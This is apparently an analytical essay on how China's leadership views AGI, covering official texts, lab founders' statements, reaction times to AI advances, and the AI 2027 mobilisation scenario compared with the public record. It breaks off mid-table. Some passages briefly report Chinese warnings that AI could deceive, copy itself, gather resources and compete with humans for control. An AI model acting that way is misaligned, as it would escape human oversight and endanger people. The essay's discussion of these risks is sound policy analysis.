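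In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xi's stated aim was 占领先机、赢得优势, in which 先机 means an early opening. Johnson in one place translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which a leader could also say about an industry such as electric cars. His other translation, "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", seems stronger than the Chinese, and would mean Xi came close to saying that the first country to succeed wins. Xi also called for better basic theory, for Chinese chips and software that work together, and for companies to lead in combining AI with industry. That month he told developers in Shanghai that AI was "a young cause, and a cause for young people", according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026).

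The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is the strongest textual evidence that Beijing wants AGI. In it, the government pledged to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" through agents, robots and other kinds of AI, and separately to develop general-purpose and industry-specific large models. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues convincingly that because AGI and general-purpose models are now separate items, the old translation no longer works for the first. Still, she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The plan is full of targets but commits only to "explore" AGI, and its summary does not mention AGI. The Party Central Committee's recommendations for the plan listed AI-driven robots as one source of future growth, alongside quantum technology, hydrogen and fusion energy, and 6G.

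At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi said, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control," as translated in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). He also called on countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, an indirect complaint about American limits on chip sales. The remark about control fits a leader who expects very powerful systems. But it also fits the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", which he has used since 2018, and he was trying to win over a foreign audience.

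On 13 September state security minister Chen Yixin called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Of these texts, his essay comes nearest to treating AI as decisive. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering", while the CAC, a regulator, published the yearly update of its safety framework and warned that AI was increasingly capable of deception. The 2025 edition, published a year before Chen's essay, had already foreseen "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" in the future, after which an AI might copy itself, gather resources and compete with humans for control. Later in September the foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to President Trump's new preference for the words "super intelligence", as reported in CNA's *China says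 it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This is probably courtesy, since the ministry was commenting on a summit partner's vocabulary.

The starkest warning came in mid-November from *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. It published an article on 智能爆发, an "intelligence explosion" (or, more loosely, "intelligence burst"), in which AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese reactions, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it contains no call to slow down.

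How much weight the warning deserves depends on its author. *Qiushi* is an organ of the Central Committee and publishes Xi's speeches, which officials must study, but it also prints essays by academics, such as a 2025 piece by a Beijing dean who wanted better unemployment insurance. Publication shows that the Party's editors find the warning acceptable, which few people would have predicted in 2023, but not that the Politburo has adopted it. Ten days later, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) presented AI as a new engine of development, citing smart vehicles, robotic arms and driverless mining trucks.

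None of these texts gives a date for AGI. They show that officials have become more willing to mention it and discuss its dangers, but not that China's leaders think it is close. Only Chen's essay comes close to suggesting that winning the race would settle the rivalry.

### What the heads of the laboratories say

Several Chinese founders talk about AGI much as their American competitors do. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Wu calls AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal and defines it as AI with more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. Baidu's Robin Li, by contrast, thinks the best systems are still far from AGI. Chinese timelines also tend to be longer than those in San Francisco. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek representative, Chen Deli, told a conference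 in November 2025 that AI could eliminate most jobs in 10 to 20 years, and that companies should warn the public which would go first.

In 2026, discussion shifted to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In July, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), told his staff about a plan for AGI research called "Touch High" (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). The company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves and put billions of dollars into what Tang called "extreme safety governance", including research on how AI reaches its decisions.

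In September Tang gave the example of an agent, running on the company's GLM-5.3 model, that did most of the work of moving a smaller model onto Chinese-made chips. The job took two weeks and increased the system's throughput 3.2 times. Engineers had built checks into each layer of the work so that the agent could tell whether a change had succeeded, and every task it completed could then be used to train its successor. Tang said that full self-improvement was still far off but that a first loop had begun to run, according to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰* (2026). His example shows AI speeding up engineering, but not yet a model designing a more intelligent one. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that by November Tang was describing self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that would also make human oversight harder.

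Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". That September, researchers in China published a preprint that sorts AI systems into five levels by how far they can improve themselves. Peter Bentley of University College London told Live Science, in *Could AI ever build itself?*, that the idea of AI producing ever better AI on its own was "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself in the real world.

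Many Chinese scientists would partly agree with Bentley. Qian found that they often describe a slower loop that runs through the physical world. In the version given by Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images, then add a body. The model predicts what its actions will do, acts, observes the result and learns from the difference. This theory suits a country with many factories and too few chips. It also allows officials to want AGI without expecting it soon. But Qian warns against relying too much on vocabulary. MiniMax, which few of its peers consider an AGI company, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code, but did not call this self-improvement.

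jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to expect AGI but not superintelligence. If officials share this view, they have less reason to think that being first is everything, since a rival with human-level AI would have a large advantage but not an unlimited one. At a summit of laboratory leaders in January 2026, the speakers were also frank about what holds them back. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese researchers quickly improve on a method once someone has proved that it works, but that too few take risks on unproven ideas, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

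Some of these views reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, believes that AGI must sense and respond to its physical and social surroundings, not only process data, according to Qian. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was passing from "weak" to "strong" AI. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan's wording closely follows the language of Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University. The two scientists may have influenced the plan's drafters, or both groups may have picked up the same phrases. Some institutes present their AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus to win support, so officials may be funding AGI work without having chosen to.

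Leaders hear other advice as well. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, both say that spreading useful AI matters more to China than pursuing AGI. Ren probably has a lot of influence with leaders, because the state depends on his company for chips.

### Chinese coverage of Western warnings

Chinese officials could also learn about AGI from the Western debate, since Chinese media cover it widely. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland sources on four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Two of the essays, AI 2027 (an American scenario of a race to superintelligence) and one by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on the risks of powerful AI, probably had more than a million Chinese readers each. About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the arguments,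 and most summaries were serious and accurate.

Only 43 per cent of them mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was central to all four essays. A financial news service published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. *The Paper*, a state-owned news site, ran a summary of AI 2027 that left China out of the timeline. The most likely explanation is that writers and editors censored themselves, since the originals remained freely accessible.

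*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests using censorship as a clue to what officials believe about AGI. If the authorities came to see AGI as a matter of national security, they might block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control over domestic discussion and issue an official line. Censorship is worth watching, but the lack of blocking so far is weak evidence that officials are indifferent, because Chinese censors worry most about material that could lead to street protests, and long essays about AI rarely do.

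Official outlets do publish warnings about AI when they come from a Chinese scientist. In February 2026 a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about an international open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Zeng said that training an AI on human feedback, the usual way of making it behave, would probably fail with a superintelligent system. He preferred to slow down slightly and build a solid basis for safety, according to People's Daily (2026). China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed an English version, noting that the views were not necessarily its own. The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" seven months later largely because that warning came from Amodei, whose essay asked for both a slower pace and tighter limits on China's access to chips.

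### How quickly Beijing has reacted to AI shocks

Past reactions are another way to think about timing. The table below shows the months from each of four events to the first clear public signal from a minister or more senior official, and then to the first binding policy, meaning a document that ministries or companies had to carry out. The figures for signals are upper limits, because officials may have spoken earlier without being noticed.

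| Event | First high-level signal | Months | First binding policy | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, beats a Go champion, March 2016 | State Council's AI plan, July 2017 | 16 | The same plan | 16 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Politburo meeting, April 2023 | 5 | Interim Measures, July 2023 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Liang's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi | About 1 | AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | 7 |
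| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | 5 | None published by late November 2026 | More than 7 |

On these figures, Beijing usually takes several months to comment publicly and at least seven to issue a policy. That would be slow if AI systems were improving themselves from week to week. But the public record may understate how fast Beijing reacts. Mint reports that officials were alarmed by Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, a month before the minister's essay, Z.ai claimed to have done so. Ministries also don't always wait for the top leadership. The CAC had already published its draft rules for chatbots when the Politburo met in April 2023.

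The individual delays are also hard to interpret. The AI Plus initiative appeared in the government's 2024 work report, before DeepSeek R1 was released, so R1 may have had little influence on the opinions of August 2025. Only the Interim Measures created legal duties for companies, and under a stricter definition of "binding" two of the other rows would have no entry. Leaders were happy to celebrate DeepSeek R1 at once as a national success, but they had reasons to discuss Mythos, a foreign threat, in private. The list is also biased, since analysts remember AlphaGo and ChatGPT partly because policies followed them and tend to forget the advances that Beijing ignored.

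With only four cases, one unusually fast or slow reaction changes the pattern. None of the four seems to have convinced China's leaders that AGI was near, so the delays show how long Beijing takes to respond to an impressive product. It might respond much faster to what it saw as an emergency.

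## Centralised mobilisation: a single national AI project

A government that saw advanced AI as an emergency might stop relying on competing companies and instead pool firms, chips and researchers in one centrally directed national project. Under this mobilisation model, the state can take chips from a company that wants to keep them, move researchers between laboratories, and choose the technical approach that everyone follows. A country where companies still make these decisions has not mobilised, even if they receive a lot of public money.

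Subsidies, state shareholdings and official talk of a "whole-nation system" can all exist without a single national project. A subsidy makes research cheaper, but the company still chooses what to build and whom to hire. A state shareholding gives the government some of the profits and perhaps a vote, but state-owned companies can still compete with one another, as China's three big telephone companies do. The "whole-nation system" (举国体制) is the Chinese practice of concentrating national resources on one technical goal. Officials now usually speak of a "new" whole-nation system, which gives companies and markets a larger role than they had under Mao, and they use the phrase for projects with very different degrees of central control.

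Under this model, the state would act late but suddenly, once something had convinced its leaders to act. It would end domestic competition to compete harder with other countries. Its most important rules would cover secrecy and security clearances rather than public chatbots, because the project's best systems might never reach the public.

Five developments would count as evidence of mobilisation:

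- Companies hand over their chips, or most new chips go to one site. A national network that sells computing time to any customer would not count.
- Researchers from rival laboratories join one organisation and share unpublished code and model weights.
- Leading laboratories stop publishing their weights and papers, and drop plans to sell shares, since listed companies have to disclose a good deal about their business.
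- The state tells researchers where to work. Limits on foreign travel are weaker evidence, because they keep people in the country without giving them a new job.
- One official or body can overrule ministries, provinces and companies on AI.

### Two American forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in June 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter on China in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". He thought China could make up for inferior chips by building more data centres and power stations, and could steal the algorithms it lacked. He expected the Party to make extraordinary efforts to compete once it understood the stakes.

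Aschenbrenner made more specific predictions about the United States. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected superintelligence to become America's most important national defence project, and American laboratories to leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, reported that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. His predictions may still be right, but the fund gave him an interest in being believed.

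In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario that gives dates and numbers for China's mobilisation. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, by about six months. AI 2027 estimates that by mid-2026 China has computing power equal to 3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 12 per cent of the world's total. Half of it is new that year, with Huawei's chips supplying the equivalent of 800,000 H100s, smuggled Nvidia chips 450,000, and legal imports 250,000.

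In the scenario, China's leader has long preferred manufacturing to software and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026, hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalise AI research. Companies must immediately start sharing information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. Many eventually move to guarded housing beside a vast new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station on China's east coast. The collective uses almost half of the country's AI computing power from the start, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to Tianwan, rising above 90 per cent by the end of the year.

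Even so, China keeps falling behind because its models are less useful for research, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's latest system. By then the zone holds 40 per cent of China's computing power. It has cut its outside connections and divided its staff into separate groups, so American cyberattacks do little immediate damage. Over the next several months nearly all new chips go there.

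*AI 2027* describes its forecast to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows", so it's fair to judge it on China's awakening to AI and the early stages of the national project, which both fall in that period.

### When pooling chips closes the gap

Mobilisation appeals to a country with fewer chips because its rival's chips are also divided among competing companies. A country with a small share of the world's computing power could match its rival's largest laboratory by pooling all of it. If *s* is the country's share of world computing power, *p* is the fraction it pools, and *L* is the share that the rival's largest laboratory uses, then the national project has a share of *s × p*. It at least matches that laboratory when *p* is at least *L ÷ s*. If *L* is larger than *s*, even pooling every chip is not enough.

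The table applies this to the scenario's figures, which come from the story and from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the story's authors. The last column is *L ÷ s*.

| Date | China's share of world compute | Part used for AGI or pooled | Chinese total for AGI | Leading American laboratory | Part China would have to pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 14% | 20%, across many companies | 3% | 5% | 36% |
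| Early 2026 | 12% | No pooling yet | – | 9% | 75% |
| Mid-2026 | 12% | Almost 50% | 6% | 14% | 117% |
| Summer 2027 | 12% | 75% | 9% | 16% | 133% |
| End of 2027 | 13% | 90% | 12% | 20% | 154% |

On these numbers, China could have closed the gap in late 2024 by pooling little more than a third of its computing power. In early 2026 it would have needed to pool three quarters. By the time China's leader recognises AI's importance in the scenario, pooling is no longer enough, because OpenBrain alone uses more computing power than all of China. This delay is central to the scenario, and on its figures the delay is why mobilisation fails to close the gap in computing power.

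Pooling would still raise China's rank among AI developers. With 12 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2027, the project would have as much as Dean forecasts for xAI and twice as much as Meta's AGI effort, though less than Google or OpenAI. It could also attempt one very large training run that no Chinese company could carry out alone, and avoid repeating the same failed experiment in five laboratories. The summary of AI 2027 gives the zone 10 per cent of world computing power, "similar to a single top U.S. AI lab". That is roughly right for the second half of 2027, but much too high for mid-2026.

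Some of the inputs are doubtful. Dean gives both 20 and 40 per cent as the share of China's computing power initially devoted to AGI. At 40 per cent, Chinese companies together would already have slightly exceeded OpenAI in late 2024. The post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that his forecast "basically completely ignores China" as a producer of chips, and that Huawei's large linked systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years. However, the scenario does count two million Huawei chips, and only a very large error would change the result. If China pooled half its chips, it would need 28 per cent of the world's computing power to match a laboratory with 14 per cent.

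Other estimates suggest that the 12 per cent was about right. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that builds on Dean's, cites a figure of 11.5 per cent for China from Epoch AI, a research institute. But Epoch measured electrical power, and Chinese chips generally do less work per watt, so China's share of actual processing is probably smaller.

Two further factors weaken the case for pooling. A pool of Nvidia and Huawei chips of different ages would be hard to connect and program, as the scenario acknowledges. If the project got only three quarters as much useful work from its chips as its rival did, China would have had to pool all the chips it owned in early 2026, rather than three quarters of them. The rival's largest laboratories are also growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025,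 and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole.

The United States could also pool its own chips, as it does in one of the scenario's two endings. Dean's group assumed that the country had 87 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2026, so an American national project would have far more than a Chinese one. Pooling helps the weaker side most if the stronger side's companies keep competing with each other, and an openly declared Chinese project could well persuade Washington to combine their efforts.

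### What else has to be true

The case for a single national AI project depends on more than computing power. It also requires that leaders recognise the stakes, pooling resources helps, researchers do useful work under central direction, the project's secrets don't leak, and the Party trusts the people who run it.

The evidence that China's leaders think AGI is near is weak, and leaders who did think so might still leave the work to companies. Supporters of the model can rightly reply that past doubts prove little, because leaders can change their minds in a week. But this makes the model hard to refute, since any year without a mobilisation can be explained as a year before leaders became convinced. Forecasters should therefore say in advance when they expect that to happen, as AI 2027 did.

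Much of China's AI computing power runs video feeds, shopping sites and other services, and a lot of it sits in small, scattered clusters. Pooling it in a national project would hurt the companies whose profits pay for new data centres. It would also end the competition that has produced good, cheap models. According to a Bloomberg report in Singapore's Business Times, DeepSeek's rivals now have to beat its performance or undercut its prices to survive, and those that can do neither are in what analysts call the "DeepSeek death zone". A national champion would face no such pressure at home. The best argument for pooling is that if AI is about to take over AI research, training one excellent system matters more than price competition, but this depends on China's leaders being right about the timing.

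The state could move chips into a single national project more easily than researchers. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* points out that many of the most talented researchers are Chinese, but a significant number of them work in leading American teams. If the project took passports and assigned jobs, those researchers would have a reason to stay in America. Such controls might also make existing staff more cautious, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu already thinks too few Chinese researchers take risks on unproven ideas. China's nuclear bomb programme partly answers this objection, because several of its leading scientists had returned from the West and worked for years in isolation. But they had come home to build a new state, while today's engineers can earn fortunes in Hangzhou or California.

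Secrecy would be a sharp change for China's best-known AI laboratories, which publish their models' weights. Several have also sold shares or plan to. A data centre that draws gigawatts of power would show up in satellite pictures and equipment orders. Supporters of a national project could answer that China would only need to hide the project's methods and weights, not its existence, as happened with its first atomic bomb. In September 1964 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, announced that China might soon test a nuclear device, but American analysts were still surprised when the explosion in October turned out to have used uranium instead of plutonium.

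The Party might not want a single project even if it could keep one secret. A team with the country's only superhuman AI would hold more power than any internet company ever had, and Beijing's treatment of Ant Group shows how it can react to much less power than that. Several weaker laboratories are easier to control than one strong one. The leadership could put the project under the army or a Party commission, but the project would lose some of the freedom that has made founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng successful. I don't see an easy solution to this conflict in either forecast.

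### The bomb, the 863 programme and the chip funds

China has responded to foreign technological threats with large state programmes before, and people who expect mobilisation often cite them. Three of these programmes differ considerably in how much control the state took.

| | Atomic bomb | 863 programme | Semiconductor funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | January 1955 | March 1986 | June 2014 |
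| Command | One secret programme; from 1962 a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai | Two government commissions, with panels of experts choosing projects | A leading group under a vice premier; professional managers investing state money |
| Method | Assigned staff and factories | Research grants in seven fields | Shares in many companies |
| Outcome | First test in October 1964 | Wide scientific gains, no single product | A much larger industry, still behind the leaders |

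Only the atomic bomb project was a full mobilisation. Mao and his colleagues decided to build the bomb in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis. The Soviet Union promised a sample weapon in 1957, refused to deliver it in 1959 and withdrew its advisers the next year. Zhou's commission, which included seven vice premiers and seven ministers, could order any ministry to supply people or materials. Some scientists disappeared from public life, and the physicist Wang Ganchang worked under a false name for 17 years. But even for its most important weapon, China did not create this single command until November 1962, almost eight years after the decision to build the bomb and less than two years before the test.

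The 863 programme is the closer parallel to AI, because China launched it in response to an American technology that might not work. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, partly in space. On 3 March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping that China must not fall behind in such technologies, and he approved their proposal two days later. That speed supports the view that Chinese leaders can act suddenly. But the government hedged against the uncertain threat by funding many kinds of research instead of building its own missile shield. It planned to spend 10 billion yuan over 15 years on biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. The grants helped to produce Chinese supercomputers and prepare for crewed spaceflight, and in 2016 the government folded the programme into a broader research scheme.

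The state had far more money for the semiconductor funds, but less control. The national fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. It bought stakes in chipmakers, memory companies and toolmakers, and local governments added their own money. SMIC and others advanced faster than many foreigners had expected, but China missed its target of meeting 70 per cent of its chip needs domestically by 2025. A much-promoted factory project in Wuhan failed without producing chips in volume, and in 2022 investigators detained several people who had run the national fund.

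These cases suggest that central command works best when the goal is clear. In 1955 everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible, the state was the only customer, price hardly mattered, and one explosion would prove that the project had succeeded. Chips are harder because a factory has to make millions of them reliably, at a price that customers will pay, with tools from hundreds of suppliers.

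AI today looks more like the chip industry. Models go out of date within months, and companies improve them with revenue and feedback from users. Nobody has a finished design for AGI, so a single project would have to decide how to divide its spending between large language models and alternatives such as the environment-trained agents that Hannas and colleagues describe. If it chose wrongly, no rival Chinese laboratory would be left to correct the mistake.

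The comparison with the bomb would be stronger if an American laboratory built AGI first. Chinese engineers would then know that it was possible, and perhaps roughly how, and the Party might care little about the cost. Mobilisation is therefore more plausible as a way to catch up after an American breakthrough than to get there first. However, China took almost ten years to build the bomb, while in AI 2027 the contest ends within about 18 months of China committing to the race.

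### The signs of 2025 and 2026

Xi used the language of mobilisation at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, calling for full use of the new whole-nation system, but he also stressed practical applications. That October, in its recommendations for the Five-Year Plan, the Party Central Committee promised "extraordinary measures" under the same system to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list did not include AI models, and the recommendations dealt with AI mainly through AI Plus. References to the whole-nation system are therefore better evidence of a mobilisation for chips than of one for AGI.

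In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though they had not banned travel completely. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage, as Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. The next month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both measures would be useful to a state that planned to conscript researchers, but a government worried only about leaks would also take them, and China has long restricted travel by officials and staff at state companies. Nobody has reported that the state is assigning researchers from private laboratories to new posts.

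The state's investment in DeepSeek is less important than it looks. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund holds about 0.28 per cent of the company, and a partnership that holds the other outside investors' money has about 8.52 per cent, according to company records cited in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), a reprint of a report by the financial news service Cailianshe. A luggage maker's stock-exchange filing, which AsiaOne reported, implies that DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan. On that valuation, the fund's stake cost about 980 million yuan, or $145 million, close to the $150 million in press reports. The fund began in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, some of it from the third semiconductor fund, and spent less than 2 per cent of that on DeepSeek.

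A small stake can still bring influence. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and received a seat on its board. The state fund has voting rights at DeepSeek, but The Paypers mentions no board seat or veto. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang kept control. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*, he told investors that he would keep building open-source models, which would be an unlikely plan for the head of a secret project.

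More state money arrived in the autumn, when some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's second funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Their investment strengthens the state's ties to the company, and Beijing could use those ties later. For now, DeepSeek is moving away from nationalisation. It has hired a bank to prepare for a possible share sale in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026).

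By late November 2026, the main elements of AI 2027's account of China compared with the public record as follows.

| Element | In the scenario | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 12% of the world's total | About 11.5%, measured by electrical power |
| Awakening | Mid-2026, with full commitment from the top leader | Stronger official warnings, but no announced change of strategy |
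| Sharing between companies | Compulsory from mid-2026 | No known compulsory scheme; many companies publish weights |
| Researchers | Merge into one collective over a year | Companies still recruit separately; DeepSeek began a large hiring drive in July |
| Guarded zone | Under way at Tianwan in 2026 | No public sign of one |
| New chips | More than 80% go to the zone | Huawei, state clouds, telephone companies and state-owned firms expected to be the first users of Huawei's newest system |

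The scenario predicted China's chip supply well, but it predicted poorly what the state would do with the chips. The lack of a merged laboratory is only weak evidence against the scenario so far, because the merger was not due to finish until 2027. The lack of a compulsory sharing scheme and of a site taking most new chips is stronger evidence, because both should have appeared by now. A secret project could exist, but if it were taking four fifths of new chips, Chinese companies would notice the shortage. At the Shanghai conference in July, Graylin and colleagues did find that computing power was short, but they described companies adapting to the shortage, not losing their supply to a national project.

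Beijing could also choose a smaller project. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a possible Chinese version of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos so they could fix security flaws. Chinese companies would share their most dangerous models for defence but keep their own chips and staff. This would take much less central control than AI 2027's collective and would suit a leadership that feared cyberattacks more than losing a race to AGI.

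The clearest reported case of mobilisation is in chipmaking. According to Reuters's sources in a December 2025 report, a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon. Former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only commercial version, helped build it. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes, and some recruits worked under false names. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip. The effort resembles one in another scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, in which China responds to its bad chips by pushing much harder to build its own lithography machines. The Shenzhen project has the secrecy and central direction that the mobilisation model predicts, and its goal, like that of the bomb project in 1955, is to reproduce something that already works abroad.

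## Industrial policy: spreading AI through the economy

The secret lithography project in Shenzhen is unusual. Much of China's public money for AI supports a looser arrangement, in which many companies compete, the central government sets goals, provinces and cities provide a large share of the funding, and officials judge success by how widely people use AI. Analysts who favour the industrial-policy model expect Beijing to respond to advanced AI by expanding this arrangement. The state would help companies find capital, computing power and customers, but the companies would still choose what to build.

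### Why use might matter more than being first

People who hold this view often compare AI with electricity, which made countries rich only once their factories and homes ran on it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy may do more for a country's long-term power than inventing it, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) applies his argument to China. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist and investor, argued similarly in 2018 that after a breakthrough the advantage passes from a few elite researchers to the many more engineers who find uses for it. He thought AGI was decades or centuries away. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay in American Affairs, calls the comparison with electricity perhaps the most influential view of AI in China.

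Huang Ping, who teaches public policy in Shenzhen, has turned this into advice for the government. In a September 2025 article, which appears in English in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he argues that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1" (inventing something new) but strong at going "from 1 to 10" (scaling it up and selling it). He would therefore spend less on basic research and have state companies and government departments buy AI products, so that developers have a reason to improve them. He wants China to keep rough parity with the United States rather than crush it. Huang attributes China's weakness at invention to the lack of a Chinese tradition of knowledge for its own sake. That explanation is hard to test, but his economic advice doesn't depend on it.

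The leadership has said similar things. State television headlined its report on the Politburo's April 2025 study session with an instruction to officials to keep AI "application-oriented", according to *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025). At that session, Xi also said he wanted officials to use tax incentives, government procurement, intellectual property rules and open access to research facilities, among other tools.

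Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's interest in efficiency, adoption and physical products partly to policy, and partly to American chip controls and smaller budgets. The policy seems to have come first. The government's 2015 Internet Plus plan already linked AI with cars, factories and homes, seven years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips. The restrictions probably strengthened the preference, because a country that can't train the largest models gains more from using smaller ones well. But leaders may not have made a final choice. According to *American Affairs*, the central government is still supporting several routes to advanced AI and has not committed to one.

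### The tools and what they cost

*Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines state support for every layer of the industry, from chips and data centres to models, software and robots. It concludes that private companies produced most of China's progress, and that public support gave an already strong sector more talent and capital. It forecasts that China will remain "at least a close second" to the United States. RAND also reported that Beijing was aiming for a $100 billion AI industry by 2030, which would add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. The industry ministry's estimate of about $180 billion in 2026 suggests that China reached the target for the AI industry years early, if the ministry is counting the same kinds of companies. Nobody has a comparable figure for the value added in other industries, which matters more to a policy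 built on adoption.

In a **guidance fund**, a government puts in the first money and sets priorities, professional managers pick the companies, and private investors often join. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a later RAND report (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), counts more than 2,100 of these funds in 2024, up from fewer than 100 ten years earlier. By 2025 the funds had commitments of more than 13 trillion yuan (about $1.8 trillion) but had invested only about half of that. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives a much lower total of 7.7 trillion yuan, probably because researchers differ on which commitments to count. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

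Shanghai used this method in January 2026, when its three main state funds selected 17 smaller funds, six of them for AI, after 53 organisations applied. The city's investment vehicles would put in 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the 17 funds' total of 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026).

RAND's study lists an $8.2 billion national government fund for AI start-ups. The fund can hold its investments for 13 years, and 60 billion of its 60.06 billion yuan came from the third national semiconductor fund, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Adding the two funds together would therefore count that money twice. Officials said the fund would invest in early-stage projects, according to Cao's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, but it later bought a small stake in DeepSeek,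 which by 2026 was China's most valuable AI start-up. Provinces that want national money usually have to commit some of their own.

**Compute vouchers.** A voucher pays part of the cost of renting time in a data centre. Most are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, although Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, has offered up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, $200,000 would rent about 11 chips for a year. That is enough to adapt a small model for a hospital or a law firm, but training a leading general model takes tens of thousands of chips. Since 2024 many cities have also issued model vouchers, which help companies buy access to AI models. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that companies can spend these only on models registered with the CAC, so the subsidy also rewards developers for following the content rules.

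The offers below come from American Affairs and the Foreign Policy Research Institute, apart from Beijing's measures on agents.

| City | Share of computing costs the city pays | Other support |
|---|---|---|
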